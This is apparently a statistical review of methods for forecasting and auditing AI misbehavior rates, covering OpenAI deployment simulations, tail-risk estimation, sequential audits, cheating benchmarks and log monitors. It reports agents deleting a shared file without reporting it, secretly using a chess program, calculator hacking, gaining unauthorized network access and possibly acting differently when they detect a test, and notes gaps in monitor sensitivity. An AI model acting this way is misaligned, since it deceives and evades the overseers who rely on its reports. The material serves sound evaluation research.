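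OpenAI then compared a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, with a simulation of GPT-5.5 on the same conversations. Such a comparison cancels out faults that affect both models equally, but not faults that affect one model more. In its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from conversations made its grader wrongly flag facts as fabricated, and that this might have affected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 differently.

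The GPT-5.6 comparison used a 10% significance level, with no correction for multiple comparisons. If 20 independent categories had no real change, about two would still appear significant by chance. This threshold is sensible for deciding what to investigate, but it is a weak basis for claiming that a particular behavior has improved.

### What the preregistration revealed

Preregistering a study means filing a plan of its hypotheses, data and tests before seeing the results. Williams and colleagues filed their first version on March 6, 2026, which they say was before GPT-5.4's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20, without changing the hypotheses or tests. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21.

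They found two mistakes. They had calculated the forecasts from the Challenging Prompts incorrectly, which made the older tests look worse than they were, and had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The table shows how the results changed.

| Version | Against the previous rate: categories won | p | Against Challenging Prompts: categories won | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
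| March 6 forecasts | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| April 20 forecasts | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The copying mistake alone accounts for practically all of the change from 0.20 to 0.66. The wrong figure made fabricated facts appear to have more than quadrupled, and the simulation was credited with predicting part of that increase. The rate actually rose by a fifth, while the simulation had predicted that it would fall by half.

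The final comparison with the Challenging Prompts is barely significant at the 5% level. Nine categories give 512 combinations of signs, and 24 of them favored the simulation at least as much as the real result did, so p = 0.047. Two more would have raised p to 0.051. Williams and colleagues write that this result should not be called confirmatory, because they made the final corrections after seeing the outcomes. That is the right standard, even though both corrections made their own method look worse. A team that checks its work more carefully after a disappointing result will find more of the mistakes that made its results look worse, and readers can't tell from the final numbers whether the team checked all its results equally carefully.

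The team made the amended forecasts without knowing the outcomes, so it couldn't have tuned them to fit. But it made them more than six weeks after the first filing, when the model was already in use, so they don't show that OpenAI could have made equally good forecasts in time for the release decision. The only forecasts made before the release did not significantly beat either alternative.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gave early estimates of the rates of disallowed content in 11 categories. OpenAI expected the real rates to be lower because the product has safeguards beyond the model's training. Williams and colleagues later measured higher rates in 10 of the 11 categories. For sexual content, the estimate was 47 per 100,000 turns and the measured rate was 110. The comparison is rough, since the two documents also give different rates for GPT-5.2, and the later figures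 may include replies that other safeguards blocked. Still, the discrepancy can be seen only because OpenAI published its estimates beforehand.

Williams and colleagues wrote in a forum post announcing the paper that "safety evals should be forecasts with post-release scorecards, not just obstacle courses". OpenAI could not produce a fair scorecard for its GPT-5.5 forecasts, because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime. It could have avoided this by keeping a copy of the old software and graders and running them again after release.

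Preregistration doesn't ensure that press coverage includes unfavorable results. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported that the simulation was right 92% of the time (12 of 13) and the older tests 54% (7 of 13), but it didn't mention that the main hypothesis failed or the 21-fold error.

### A detection threshold for new kinds of misbehavior

The team's third hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misbehavior above a threshold rate in real use. To test it, the researchers audited about 700,000 post-release turns. They assumed that the audit would find any new kind that occurred at least 10 times in the sample, and that there were at most 10 new kinds. They wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any new kind above that rate.

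Dividing this 5% evenly among the 10 kinds allows the audit at most a 0.5% chance of missing each one. By the union bound, the reasoning behind the Bonferroni correction, its chance of missing at least one kind is then at most the sum, 5%.

The audit can miss a kind only if it occurs nine times or fewer. With an expected count of λ, the Poisson formula gives the condition

e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ⁹/9!) = 0.005.

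The solution is λ ≈ 20. A kind of misbehavior with 20 expected occurrences will produce at least 10 of them 99.5% of the time. Dividing by the sample size gives the detection threshold:

20 / 700,000 ≈ 2.9 per 100,000 turns

Changing the assumptions changes the threshold as follows.

| Occurrences the audit needs | New kinds allowed for | Expected occurrences | Threshold per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
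| 1 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 10 | 5.3 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 1 | 15.7 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 20.0 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 100 | 23.7 | 3.4 |

The top row is the rule of three. Allowing for 100 new kinds instead of 10 barely changes the figures, so a wrong guess about how many there might be does little harm. Requiring 10 occurrences changes the figures much more.

The audit found no new kind of misbehavior. If the assumptions hold, the researchers can conclude that no new kind occurred in more than about 2.9 of every 100,000 turns, which still allows about 29,000 cases in a billion turns. The threshold before release would be higher because there is less data. By the same rule, a simulation based on all 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations would have a threshold of 10 per 100,000, which is the old rate in the running example.

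The weakest assumption is that the audit finds every kind of misbehavior that occurs 10 times. If it detects only half of the cases it reads and still needs 10 to identify a new kind, the threshold doubles to 5.7 per 100,000. If it detects a tenth, the threshold is 29 per 100,000. These figures assume that the audit misses cases at random. If it always classifies a certain kind of misbehavior as normal, it will miss every case of that kind, however large the sample. It could also split one new kind into several, as drug-safety databases do with swollen eyelids, so that none reaches 10 cases.

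The evidence for the assumption is that the same kind of audit, applied in retrospect to a simulation of GPT-5.1, would have found calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence, based on one fairly common behavior. They also already knew about calculator hacking by then. Even if they hadn't, an audit that finds only 5% of new kinds of misbehavior would still have a 5% chance of succeeding in a single attempt, so one success doesn't rule out such an audit.

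A better test would be to plant 60 invented kinds of misbehavior in the sample, with 10 cases of each, without telling the auditors. If the audit found all 60, the rule of three would put the share of kinds it misses below about 5%. This result would be convincing only if the planted kinds were as hard to recognize as real ones.

### Rates that change while the model stays the same

Williams and colleagues also tracked misbehavior rates weekly. In the typical category, rates varied more within one model's deployment than between models, but in the categories with the largest swings, the changes between models were bigger.

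Some of the weekly variation must be chance. If the 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations were spread evenly over the seven and a half weeks they cover, each week would have about 27,000, and a misbehavior with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would occur fewer than three times a week on average. OpenAI also updated the system prompt, its standing instructions to the model, during these periods. The rest of the variation probably comes from changes in what people ask.

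Suppose the old model's true failure rate drifts between 7 and 14 per 100,000 turns over a few months. An auditor might compare a million turns from its best week with a million from the new model, collected when either model would fail 14 times per 100,000. The auditor would find about 70 failures for the old model and 140 for the new one, a gap of 4.8 standard deviations. The test would correctly rule out chance, but the two models are equally reliable, and the gap arises because the samples were collected at different times.

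The GPT-5.2 sample runs from December 11 to January 31, which includes the winter holidays, while the GPT-5.4 sample covers two weeks in March. The observed doubling of hateful content between the two samples could therefore partly reflect a change in users.

The simulations help separate the two explanations because they give both models the same conversation openings. On GPT-5.2's conversations, hateful content rose from 14.3 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 25.1 with GPT-5.4. This increase was 1.8-fold, compared with 2.2-fold in real use, so most of the doubling seems to come from the model. Sexual content rose from 88.7 to 110.2 in real use but fell from 100.3 to 92.1 in the simulations, which suggests that users or other parts of the product had changed.

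Drift also affects which conversations a developer should use. Conversations from a long period cover more kinds of request, but recent ones are closer to what the new model will receive. Williams and colleagues used long periods and later concluded that recent data might have been better.

### Simulating coding agents

Coding agents are harder to simulate because they edit files, run commands and contact other systems. An unreleased model with real access could cause the damage the forecast is meant to predict, so OpenAI has a second model simulate the response to each command. This second model has access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, records of past commands and read-only versions of network services.

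Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI's own staff. They showed another model a real and a simulated ending to the same task and asked it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% with it, nearly the 50% expected from guessing. The endings therefore look alike to that model, but misbehavior is so rare that its rate could still differ considerably between real and simulated endings.

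OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported a simulation of 54,218 such tasks. A monitor flagged serious misbehavior, such as deleting data without permission, in 34 tasks with GPT-6 Astra and 73 with GPT-5.6 Sol. If each flag were equally likely to come from either model, this split would be almost four standard deviations from an even one, so chance is a poor explanation.

A better alternative explanation is that Astra noticed it was in a simulation. Its reasoning showed signs of this in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That is reassuring, but Astra may have recognized other simulated tasks without mentioning it.

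The simulation had been much harder to recognize in ordinary chat. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify conversations, it labeled 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests.

### Public conversations as a substitute for private logs

Outside researchers can't run this simulation on OpenAI's logs because users' conversations are private. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests a public substitute called WildChat. WildChat's creators collected a million conversations in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their chats published.

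Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, had five of its newer models write a new final reply to about 100,000 WildChat conversations and compared the resulting forecasts with the company's private data. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. For GPT-5.1, the new replies also contained calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one, even though the models in the original conversations did not have this fault.

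In Williams and colleagues' comparison of three models, the average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent private data. In 63.9% of cases, predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more often. That is better than guessing but weak evidence about any particular suspicion. If an outside researcher thought there was a 10% chance that a new model was worse in some way, a WildChat result predicting that it was worse would raise the probability to only about 16%.

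Sample size is a further limit. In the running example, comparing 100,000 turns from each model would detect the doubling only 57% of the time, even if WildChat matched current use perfectly. A researcher could improve those odds by using more of WildChat's million conversations. Generating several replies to each one would help less, because the extra replies would add information only about the same requests.

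Outsiders also can't see most models' private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to judge deception. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised Sheahan and Carroll's average error for deception categories from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. A grader that sees only a confident answer can hardly tell that the model is hiding doubts.

Forecasts based on WildChat are least accurate for misbehavior involving tools and long tasks, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished work. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for these categories as for the rest. That figure can't be the same kind of average as the 3.6-fold error, because the 3.6-fold error covers most of the same categories, but a separate statistical comparison also found significantly worse forecasts for these categories. This is unsurprising,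 since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two user messages and 3% contain only a greeting.

Public conversations allow comparisons between companies, which no company can make with its own logs. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. For the 11 models in both rankings, the results closely matched those from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool. Sheahan and Carroll warn that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI's models. Using a different judge hardly changed the ranking, but that judge was also an OpenAI model.

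Sheahan and Carroll want AI companies to check newer public datasets against their private logs, particularly datasets of long tasks that involve tools. A company could also run an outside auditor's grader on its logs and return only the counts, without revealing any conversations. The auditor would have to choose the dates and the sampling rule in advance, because a company that could choose the dates could make almost any model look better than its predecessor.

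## Finding failures too rare to sample

OpenAI's simulations and the WildChat forecasts detect a failure only if it appears in the sample, so they would probably miss one that occurs once in 10 million conversations. Generating and grading enough replies to find it before every release would be expensive.

An auditor can give an AI model the same input 10,000 times under identical conditions. Drug trials and criminal courts can't repeat events this way. The court that tried Lucia de Berk, for example, could not rerun the same night shift to count how often a patient died. An auditor can also alter the model so that it fails more often. These methods can reveal very rare failures with a few hundred or a few thousand replies, but estimating the failure rate in real use from the results requires further assumptions.

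### Running the same input again

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open-weight models on 313 harmful requests, such as one for an email that would trick people into revealing their bank details. None of the requests used a jailbreak, a trick for getting around safety training. The researchers first took one reply to each request, with the model always choosing the most likely next word. They then took 10,000 replies with the usual randomness.

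| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one try | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

More tries can also change which model looks safer. At first, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 tries it had given them to more requests.

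The last column may be too high, because the grader had 10,000 chances to make a mistake on each request. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 at random, it would flag at least one reply to 63% of requests even if the model never misbehaved. An auditor who relies on a handful of flagged replies among thousands of reruns should therefore read those replies.

Rerunning a request also tests only one wording of it. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more likely to draw a harmful reply. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's chance of a harmful reply rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. In a check on 100 requests, with 100 tries per wording, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of the originals and 61% of the worst rewordings.

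If a user reports a failure and 1,000 reruns don't reproduce it, the report may still be accurate. The auditor may have left out part of the conversation or changed a few words.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues use elicitation probabilities to forecast how a model will respond to queries that nobody has tried yet. Let Q(n) be the value such that only one query in n has an elicitation probability at least that high. The riskiest of n queries will have an elicitation probability of roughly Q(n), so an estimate of Q(100,000) is a forecast of the highest elicitation probability among 100,000 queries.

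To make the forecast, they convert each probability p to a score that rises with p:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other maxima, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern. The logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls in nearly a straight line:

ln(share above ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. Setting the share to 1/n, solving for ψ and converting back to a probability gives

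−ln Q(n) = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a).

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore shrinks −ln Q by the same factor. If that factor is one half and the riskiest of 100 queries has a 1-in-100-million chance of producing the behavior, the riskiest of 1,000 would have a 1-in-10,000 chance, and the riskiest of 10,000 would have a 1-in-100 chance.

| Queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest |
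|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 million | about 1 in 3 |

An evaluation that tried 1,000 of these queries once each would almost certainly find no failures. But if it measured each query's probability of failure, the highest probability among 100 queries and the highest among 1,000 would be enough to predict failures at 100,000.

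A probability of 1 in 100 million is too small to measure by rerunning a query. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues instead calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence, or of a key word in it, which takes only a single pass through the model. But the model can word the same instructions in many ways, so the probability of one exact sentence can be far below the probability of a harmful reply.

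They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, forecasting results for up to about a thousand times more queries than they had evaluated. Across all settings, 72% of forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of 10 of the true probability. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the share was 86%. Some misses were very large, since the average error across all settings, calculated on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50.

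The main method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is more dangerous than being too high. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, were too low 72% of the time. In a smaller experiment with real repeated sampling, the main method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the riskiest query's probability would exceed one half.

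The extrapolation fails if deployment queries differ from the evaluation queries, as happens when attackers adapt to a model or users find new uses for it. It also fails if the evaluation set is too small to include the dangerous kind of query. If one user in 50,000 pastes in an effective jailbreak, an evaluation set of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing none, and the fitted line will then describe only ordinary requests. Because the line depends on ten points, a few unusual queries can also change its slope.

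Jones and colleagues think the same line could be extended to billions of queries. For an evaluation of 1,000 queries, that would mean extrapolating six orders of magnitude, about twice as far as they tested, and the pattern they found may not hold that far.

Even a forecast within a factor of 10 can't distinguish 10 failures per 100,000 turns from 20. The method is better suited to harms where a single success matters. For such harms, Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure anywhere in deployment,

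1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ),

where each p is one query's elicitation probability. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance, the total is 63%, although no single query is at all risky.

### Sampling from a more harmful model

Angell and colleagues estimate the chance that a query draws any harmful reply, not just one exact sentence, and they need far fewer reruns. They use a method called importance sampling, in which they alter the model so that it misbehaves often, sample replies from the altered model, and then correct the estimate for the alteration.

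To alter the model, they compare its internal activity on harmful and harmless requests. The average difference gives a direction associated with refusing, and partly removing that direction makes the model refuse less. For each sampled reply x, they calculate how probable it is under both models. If h(x) is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k replies is the average of

h(x) × (probability of x under the real model / probability of x under the altered model).

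Suppose a query has only three possible replies.

| Reply | Real model | Altered model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.99% | 60% | 0 |
| Harmful reply A | 0.008% | 30% | 0.000267 |
| Harmful reply B | 0.002% | 10% | 0.0002 |

The true probability of harm is 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. An auditor who took 500 replies from the real model would see no harmful ones 95% of the time. If the auditor takes 500 from the altered model instead and gets A 160 times and B 45 times, the estimate is

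(160 × 0.000267 + 45 × 0.0002) / 500 ≈ 0.000103,

which is only 3% too high. Matching the typical accuracy of this method with plain sampling would take more than 3 million replies.

Savings in practice are much smaller, because a reply can run to hundreds of words and the ratio of its probabilities under the two models varies enormously from one reply to the next. Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and that 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

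The method can also fail without any obvious sign. Suppose the altered model gives reply A only 0.1% of the time and reply B 39.9% of the time. A's weight is now 0.08. There is a 61% chance that A never appears in 500 replies, in which case the estimate will be about 0.00002, a fifth of the true value. If A appears once, the estimate rises to about 0.00018. The estimates would average out to the true value over many repetitions, but an auditor who ran the test once would probably get a figure that was far too low, and about 200 examples of B would make it look precise.

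Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping the altered model close to the real one. They can blend the two models' probabilities, or have the altered model write only the opening words and the real model finish the reply. They choose the combination that should give the most stable estimates. For every model they tested, the chosen combination had a lower error than the alternatives.

The estimates were checked against 10,000 plainly sampled replies per query. If the true probability of a harmful reply is 1 in 10,000, a sample of that size will contain one on average and none 37% of the time. Some of the estimates are as low as 1 in 200 billion, which no practical amount of plain sampling could confirm.

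The method requires access to the model's weights, so a developer can use it but an outside auditor of ChatGPT or Claude can't. Its results also depend on the grader. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single replies from models that do not reason before answering, although they explain how to extend it to longer conversations.

They suggest that their estimates could replace the exact-sentence probabilities in Jones and colleagues' forecasts. In a first test, they used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request had versions in both groups. Predicting the risk of a new request would be harder.

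### Hunting for the group that fails most

An auditor who doesn't know which queries to rerun can use the method of Zhou and colleagues, in which the auditor uses the results so far to choose what kind of case to try next and can stop at any time. Searching for the worst group and then testing it on the same cases would normally repeat the mistake investigators made with the Juliana hospital data. E-values, a running measure of evidence that works like a bettor's wealth, avoid this mistake because the auditor bets on each case before seeing its result.

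The null hypothesis is that the model meets a minimum standard in every group that makes up at least 5% of inputs. The auditor repeatedly picks a group, draws a random case from it and bets that the model will do worse than the standard. If the auditor's wealth reaches 20 times its starting amount, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis. The chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however many groups the auditor searches.

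One of their experiments used an AI system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as whether they have stable housing, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but between 58% and 100% of the time depending on the category of fact. Zhou and colleagues set the standard at 83%. For an auditor who bets that accuracy in the worst category is 58%, each correct answer multiplies wealth by 0.58/0.83 ≈ 0.70, and each error multiplies it by 0.42/0.17 ≈ 2.47. If the bet is right, the logarithm of wealth grows by an average of

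0.58 × ln 0.70 + 0.42 × ln 2.47 ≈ 0.172

per case. Reaching ln 20 ≈ 3.0 therefore takes about 17 cases.

This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' simulations, in which an auditor who already knew the failing group needed only 15 to 25 observations in the fastest cases, and auditors who had to find the group needed more. The best automated auditor that had to search spread its bets over many possible starting times, so losses during the search did not use up all its money.

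So few observations are enough only when failures are common. In the running example, if the new model's 20 failures per 100,000 turns all came from a group with 5% of turns, that group's rate would be 400 per 100,000. An auditor who knew which group to test would need about 560 of its turns on average to show that its rate was above 20 per 100,000. That is many more than 20 turns, but detecting the doubling in ordinary traffic with the same threshold of 20 would take 77,500.

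Rejecting the null hypothesis is evidence that at least one sufficiently large group falls below the standard. It doesn't identify the worst group or measure its failure rate, and the auditor may have moved between several groups before the rejection. The 5% minimum group size is a share of the inputs the auditor draws from, so if another AI model wrote those inputs, the failing group might be much rarer in real users' inputs.

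Passing an audit proves less than failing one. Zhou and colleagues test a second null hypothesis, that the auditor's strategy will find a failing group within a set budget of cases. Rejecting it means the model has passed this particular audit. They prove that the probability of a valid test rejecting this hypothesis before the budget runs out is no higher than the test's false-alarm probability. They also prove that passing certifies the model in general only if the strategy is sure to eventually find a failing group if one exists, and only as the budget grows without limit. In their simulations, auditors with fixed sampling plans frequently passed models that had a failing group.

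### Testing whether a model has changed

A company can also update a model that has already passed an audit. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, developed a sequential test for this situation, which needs no access to the model's weights. The auditor sends each prompt to both the old and the new version, and a grader scores both replies from 0 to 1. A small neural network φ, trained on the earlier results, decides how to bet on the next pair. The pair then multiplies the bettor's wealth by

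[1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score)] / e^ε.

The tolerance ε is the largest difference the auditor is willing to ignore. With ε = 0, any change in the distribution of scores will eventually raise an alarm.

Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three models in stages and tested whether the replies had become more toxic. For Llama, the test detected almost 80% of even the slightest changes within 2,000 prompts, and larger changes took fewer. When they compared a model with itself, fewer than 5% of tests raised a false alarm, even after 4,000 prompts. Detecting a large difference in translation quality between Llama and a model built for many languages took only about 100 prompts.

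These numbers are small because the changes affected scores on many prompts. For a rare failure that either happens or doesn't, the best bet gives the same factors as the earlier test of two models on the same requests. Even an auditor who knew the best bet in advance would need about 180,000 prompts on average to detect the doubling in the running example.

With a tolerance, the test might never detect a doubling from 10 to 20 per 100,000. In one experiment, Richter and colleagues set the tolerance, ε, to about 0.0038, the difference they measured between Llama and the same model with different sampling settings. By their measure, the doubling is a difference of less than 0.0001, so the test would treat it as no change, however many prompts the auditor sent. Richter and colleagues also warn that their test isn't designed for very isolated changes, such as a backdoor that only a secret phrase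 activates.

### Cheating in 25 chosen scenarios

Many published misbehavior rates come from a fixed set of scenarios. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios and keep them private so they don't end up in training data. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up space in a shared folder. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

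| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

A score of 0.8% does not mean that GPT-6.2 Astra cheats on 800 of every 100,000 real tasks. The rate in deployment depends on how often each kind of situation occurs:

deployment rate = sum over situations of (share of real tasks × cheating rate in that situation).

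If one real task in 1,000 resembled the scenarios, and agents never cheated on the rest, Astra would cheat on 0.8 of every 100,000 tasks and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 63. If one task in 10 resembled them, the figures would be 80 and 6,280. Gray Swan's average weights every scenario equally, so it is like a sample from Angell and colleagues' altered model that hasn't been corrected for the alteration.

Two models could even rank differently in real use than on a test. Suppose a test has 25 scenarios. Model X cheats in 20% of runs of one scenario and never in the other 24, while model Y cheats in 2% of runs of every scenario. X has the better score, 0.8% against 2%. If half of real tasks were like the scenario where X cheats, X would cheat on 10% of tasks and Y still on 2%. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) makes the general point that "safer than its predecessor" means a better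 score on tests that someone built.

Small changes in a situation can greatly change how often AI models cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports that in networks of 256 AI agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) describes a rerun of a test in which GPT-6 Astra was supposed to play chess using its own ability. The model secretly used a chess program in all 20 games, but in none of the five games played after Hoang added a definition of "your own ability". A split this complete would occur by chance only about once in 53,000 times, although with five games the true rate under the new wording could still be as high as 45%.

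The number of scenarios also limits the precision of each score. Faisal reports that Gray Swan ran every variant of a scenario five times, but more runs would only measure the same 25 scenarios more accurately. Model X's score of 0.8% comes from a single scenario, and its standard error, calculated from the variation between scenarios, is also 0.8 percentage points. If one in 25 similar scenarios makes the model cheat, a new set of 25 would include none that do 36% of the time, and the model would score zero.

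The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is much too large to explain this way. Even if Gemini 3.8 Flash always cheated in some scenarios and never in others, its standard error would be only about 10 percentage points. But the gap between Astra and Sol could come from a single scenario in which Sol's cheating rate was 7.5 percentage points higher, so it is poor evidence that Astra is more honest. Even if a model cheated in none of the 25 scenarios, the upper limit from the exact version of the rule of three would be cheating in 11% of similar scenarios. That limit assumes that Gray Swan chose its scenarios at random from a larger set, which nobody can do when writing them by hand.

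Other testers have found cheating in quite different tasks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Gray Swan's scenarios are therefore unlikely to have created the problem, but this finding doesn't show how often agents cheat in ordinary use. The measured rate also depends on the grader. NIST, the US standards agency, says its cheating figures show what its tool detected and are not "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model".

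A developer could estimate the missing weights from its logs. It might grade 10,000 real tasks for whether they offered an opportunity to cheat, which should be far more common than cheating itself. If 100 offered one, the developer would estimate the share of such tasks at 1%, to within about a tenth of its value. Multiplying that share by a score of 0.8% gives a deployment rate of 8 per 100,000 tasks, provided that the scenarios resemble the real opportunities. If just one of the 25 scenarios produced the whole score, as happened with model X, nearly all the statistical uncertainty in that rate would come from the small number of scenarios.

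## What few or no alerts from a company's monitors prove

A developer can use another AI model to read all of its deployed models' logs instead of sampling them by hand. This monitor raises an alert when something looks wrong. In March 2026 OpenAI published results from the monitor it runs on the coding agents its staff use. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that the monitor had read tens of millions of task records in five months. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misbehavior such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system.

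That is hundreds of times the 80,000 turns needed to detect the doubling in the running example. But how much the lack of serious alerts proves depends on how many serious cases the monitor would have missed.

### What zero alerts can show

A monitor's sensitivity, s, is the share of real cases that it flags. If serious misbehavior occurs in a record with probability p, the record triggers a correct alert with probability sp. By the rule of three, zero alerts in N records put the upper limit on sp at about 3/N. The upper limit on the rate itself is therefore

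p ≈ 3/(sN).

OpenAI's "tens of millions" is not an exact count, so the table assumes 30 million records.

| Sensitivity | Upper limit on the rate | Expected cases in 30 million records at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 10 million | 3 |
| 90% | 1 in 9 million | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1 in 5 million | 6 |
| 10% | 1 in 1 million | 30 |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 | 3,000 |

The limit in the bottom row equals the old rate in the running example. If the sensitivity were zero, there would be no limit, because a monitor that can't detect serious misbehavior never reports any.

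Zero alerts are much better evidence about false alarms. If the monitor wrongly gave its highest rating to one harmless record in a million, it would have done so about 30 times. Its false-alarm rate for that rating is therefore probably below 1 in 10 million. But a monitor usually achieves such a low rate by requiring more evidence before it raises an alert, which lowers its sensitivity.

The monitor might also have flagged a serious case but rated it only moderate. OpenAI's safety and security staff reviewed the moderate alerts, so they would have had a good chance of correcting the error.

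### Estimating what a monitor misses

According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported through internal channels, as well as others they had not reported. The value of this evidence depends partly on the number of reports. If employees reported 10 cases and the monitor flagged all 10, the exact version of the rule of three gives a lower limit of 74% for its sensitivity to such cases. If it flagged 60 out of 60, the lower limit would be 95%.

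More importantly, employees don't report a random sample of cases. Ecologists face a similar difficulty when they estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. If one catch contains A fish, the other contains B, and C fish appear in both, the estimated total is A × B / C. This works only if being in one catch doesn't make a fish more likely to be in the other.

Suppose there are 100 real cases of misbehavior, 20 obvious and 80 subtle. The monitor flags all 20 obvious cases and 8 subtle ones, and employees report 10 of the obvious ones. The formula then estimates a total of 28 × 10 / 10 = 28 cases. Because the monitor flagged every case that employees reported, its sensitivity looks like 100%, but it is actually 28%. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, so this agreement is not evidence about sensitivity to the most serious cases.

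Deliberate tests are more useful because the testers know how many they ran. The published figure includes the tests that triggered alerts but not those that didn't. If OpenAI reported that the monitor had caught 270 of 300 staged cases of serious misbehavior, readers could use 90% as the sensitivity and put the upper limit at about 1 in 9 million. That limit would apply only to misbehavior similar to the staged cases, and a model may also behave differently when it is watched.

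A search can miss cases because they are in records it doesn't cover. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which the company thought its Claude models could have reached the internet. The search found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorized access to another organization's systems. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, Anthropic discovered a set that the search had overlooked, which contained a fourth incident. A search's overall sensitivity is therefore the share of all cases that are in the records it covers, multiplied by the share of those cases that it catches.

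Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed in the second stage. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. If each stage catches 90% of the cases that reach it, the whole search catches 81%.

The search found all four known incidents again, but this is limited evidence of its sensitivity, because a search that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four 5% of the time. Such a search would miss both of two further incidents 28% of the time but all of ten only about 0.2% of the time. The result is therefore good evidence against many undiscovered incidents but weak evidence against one or two. Even this overstates the evidence, because Anthropic already knew about the four incidents when it ran the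 search.

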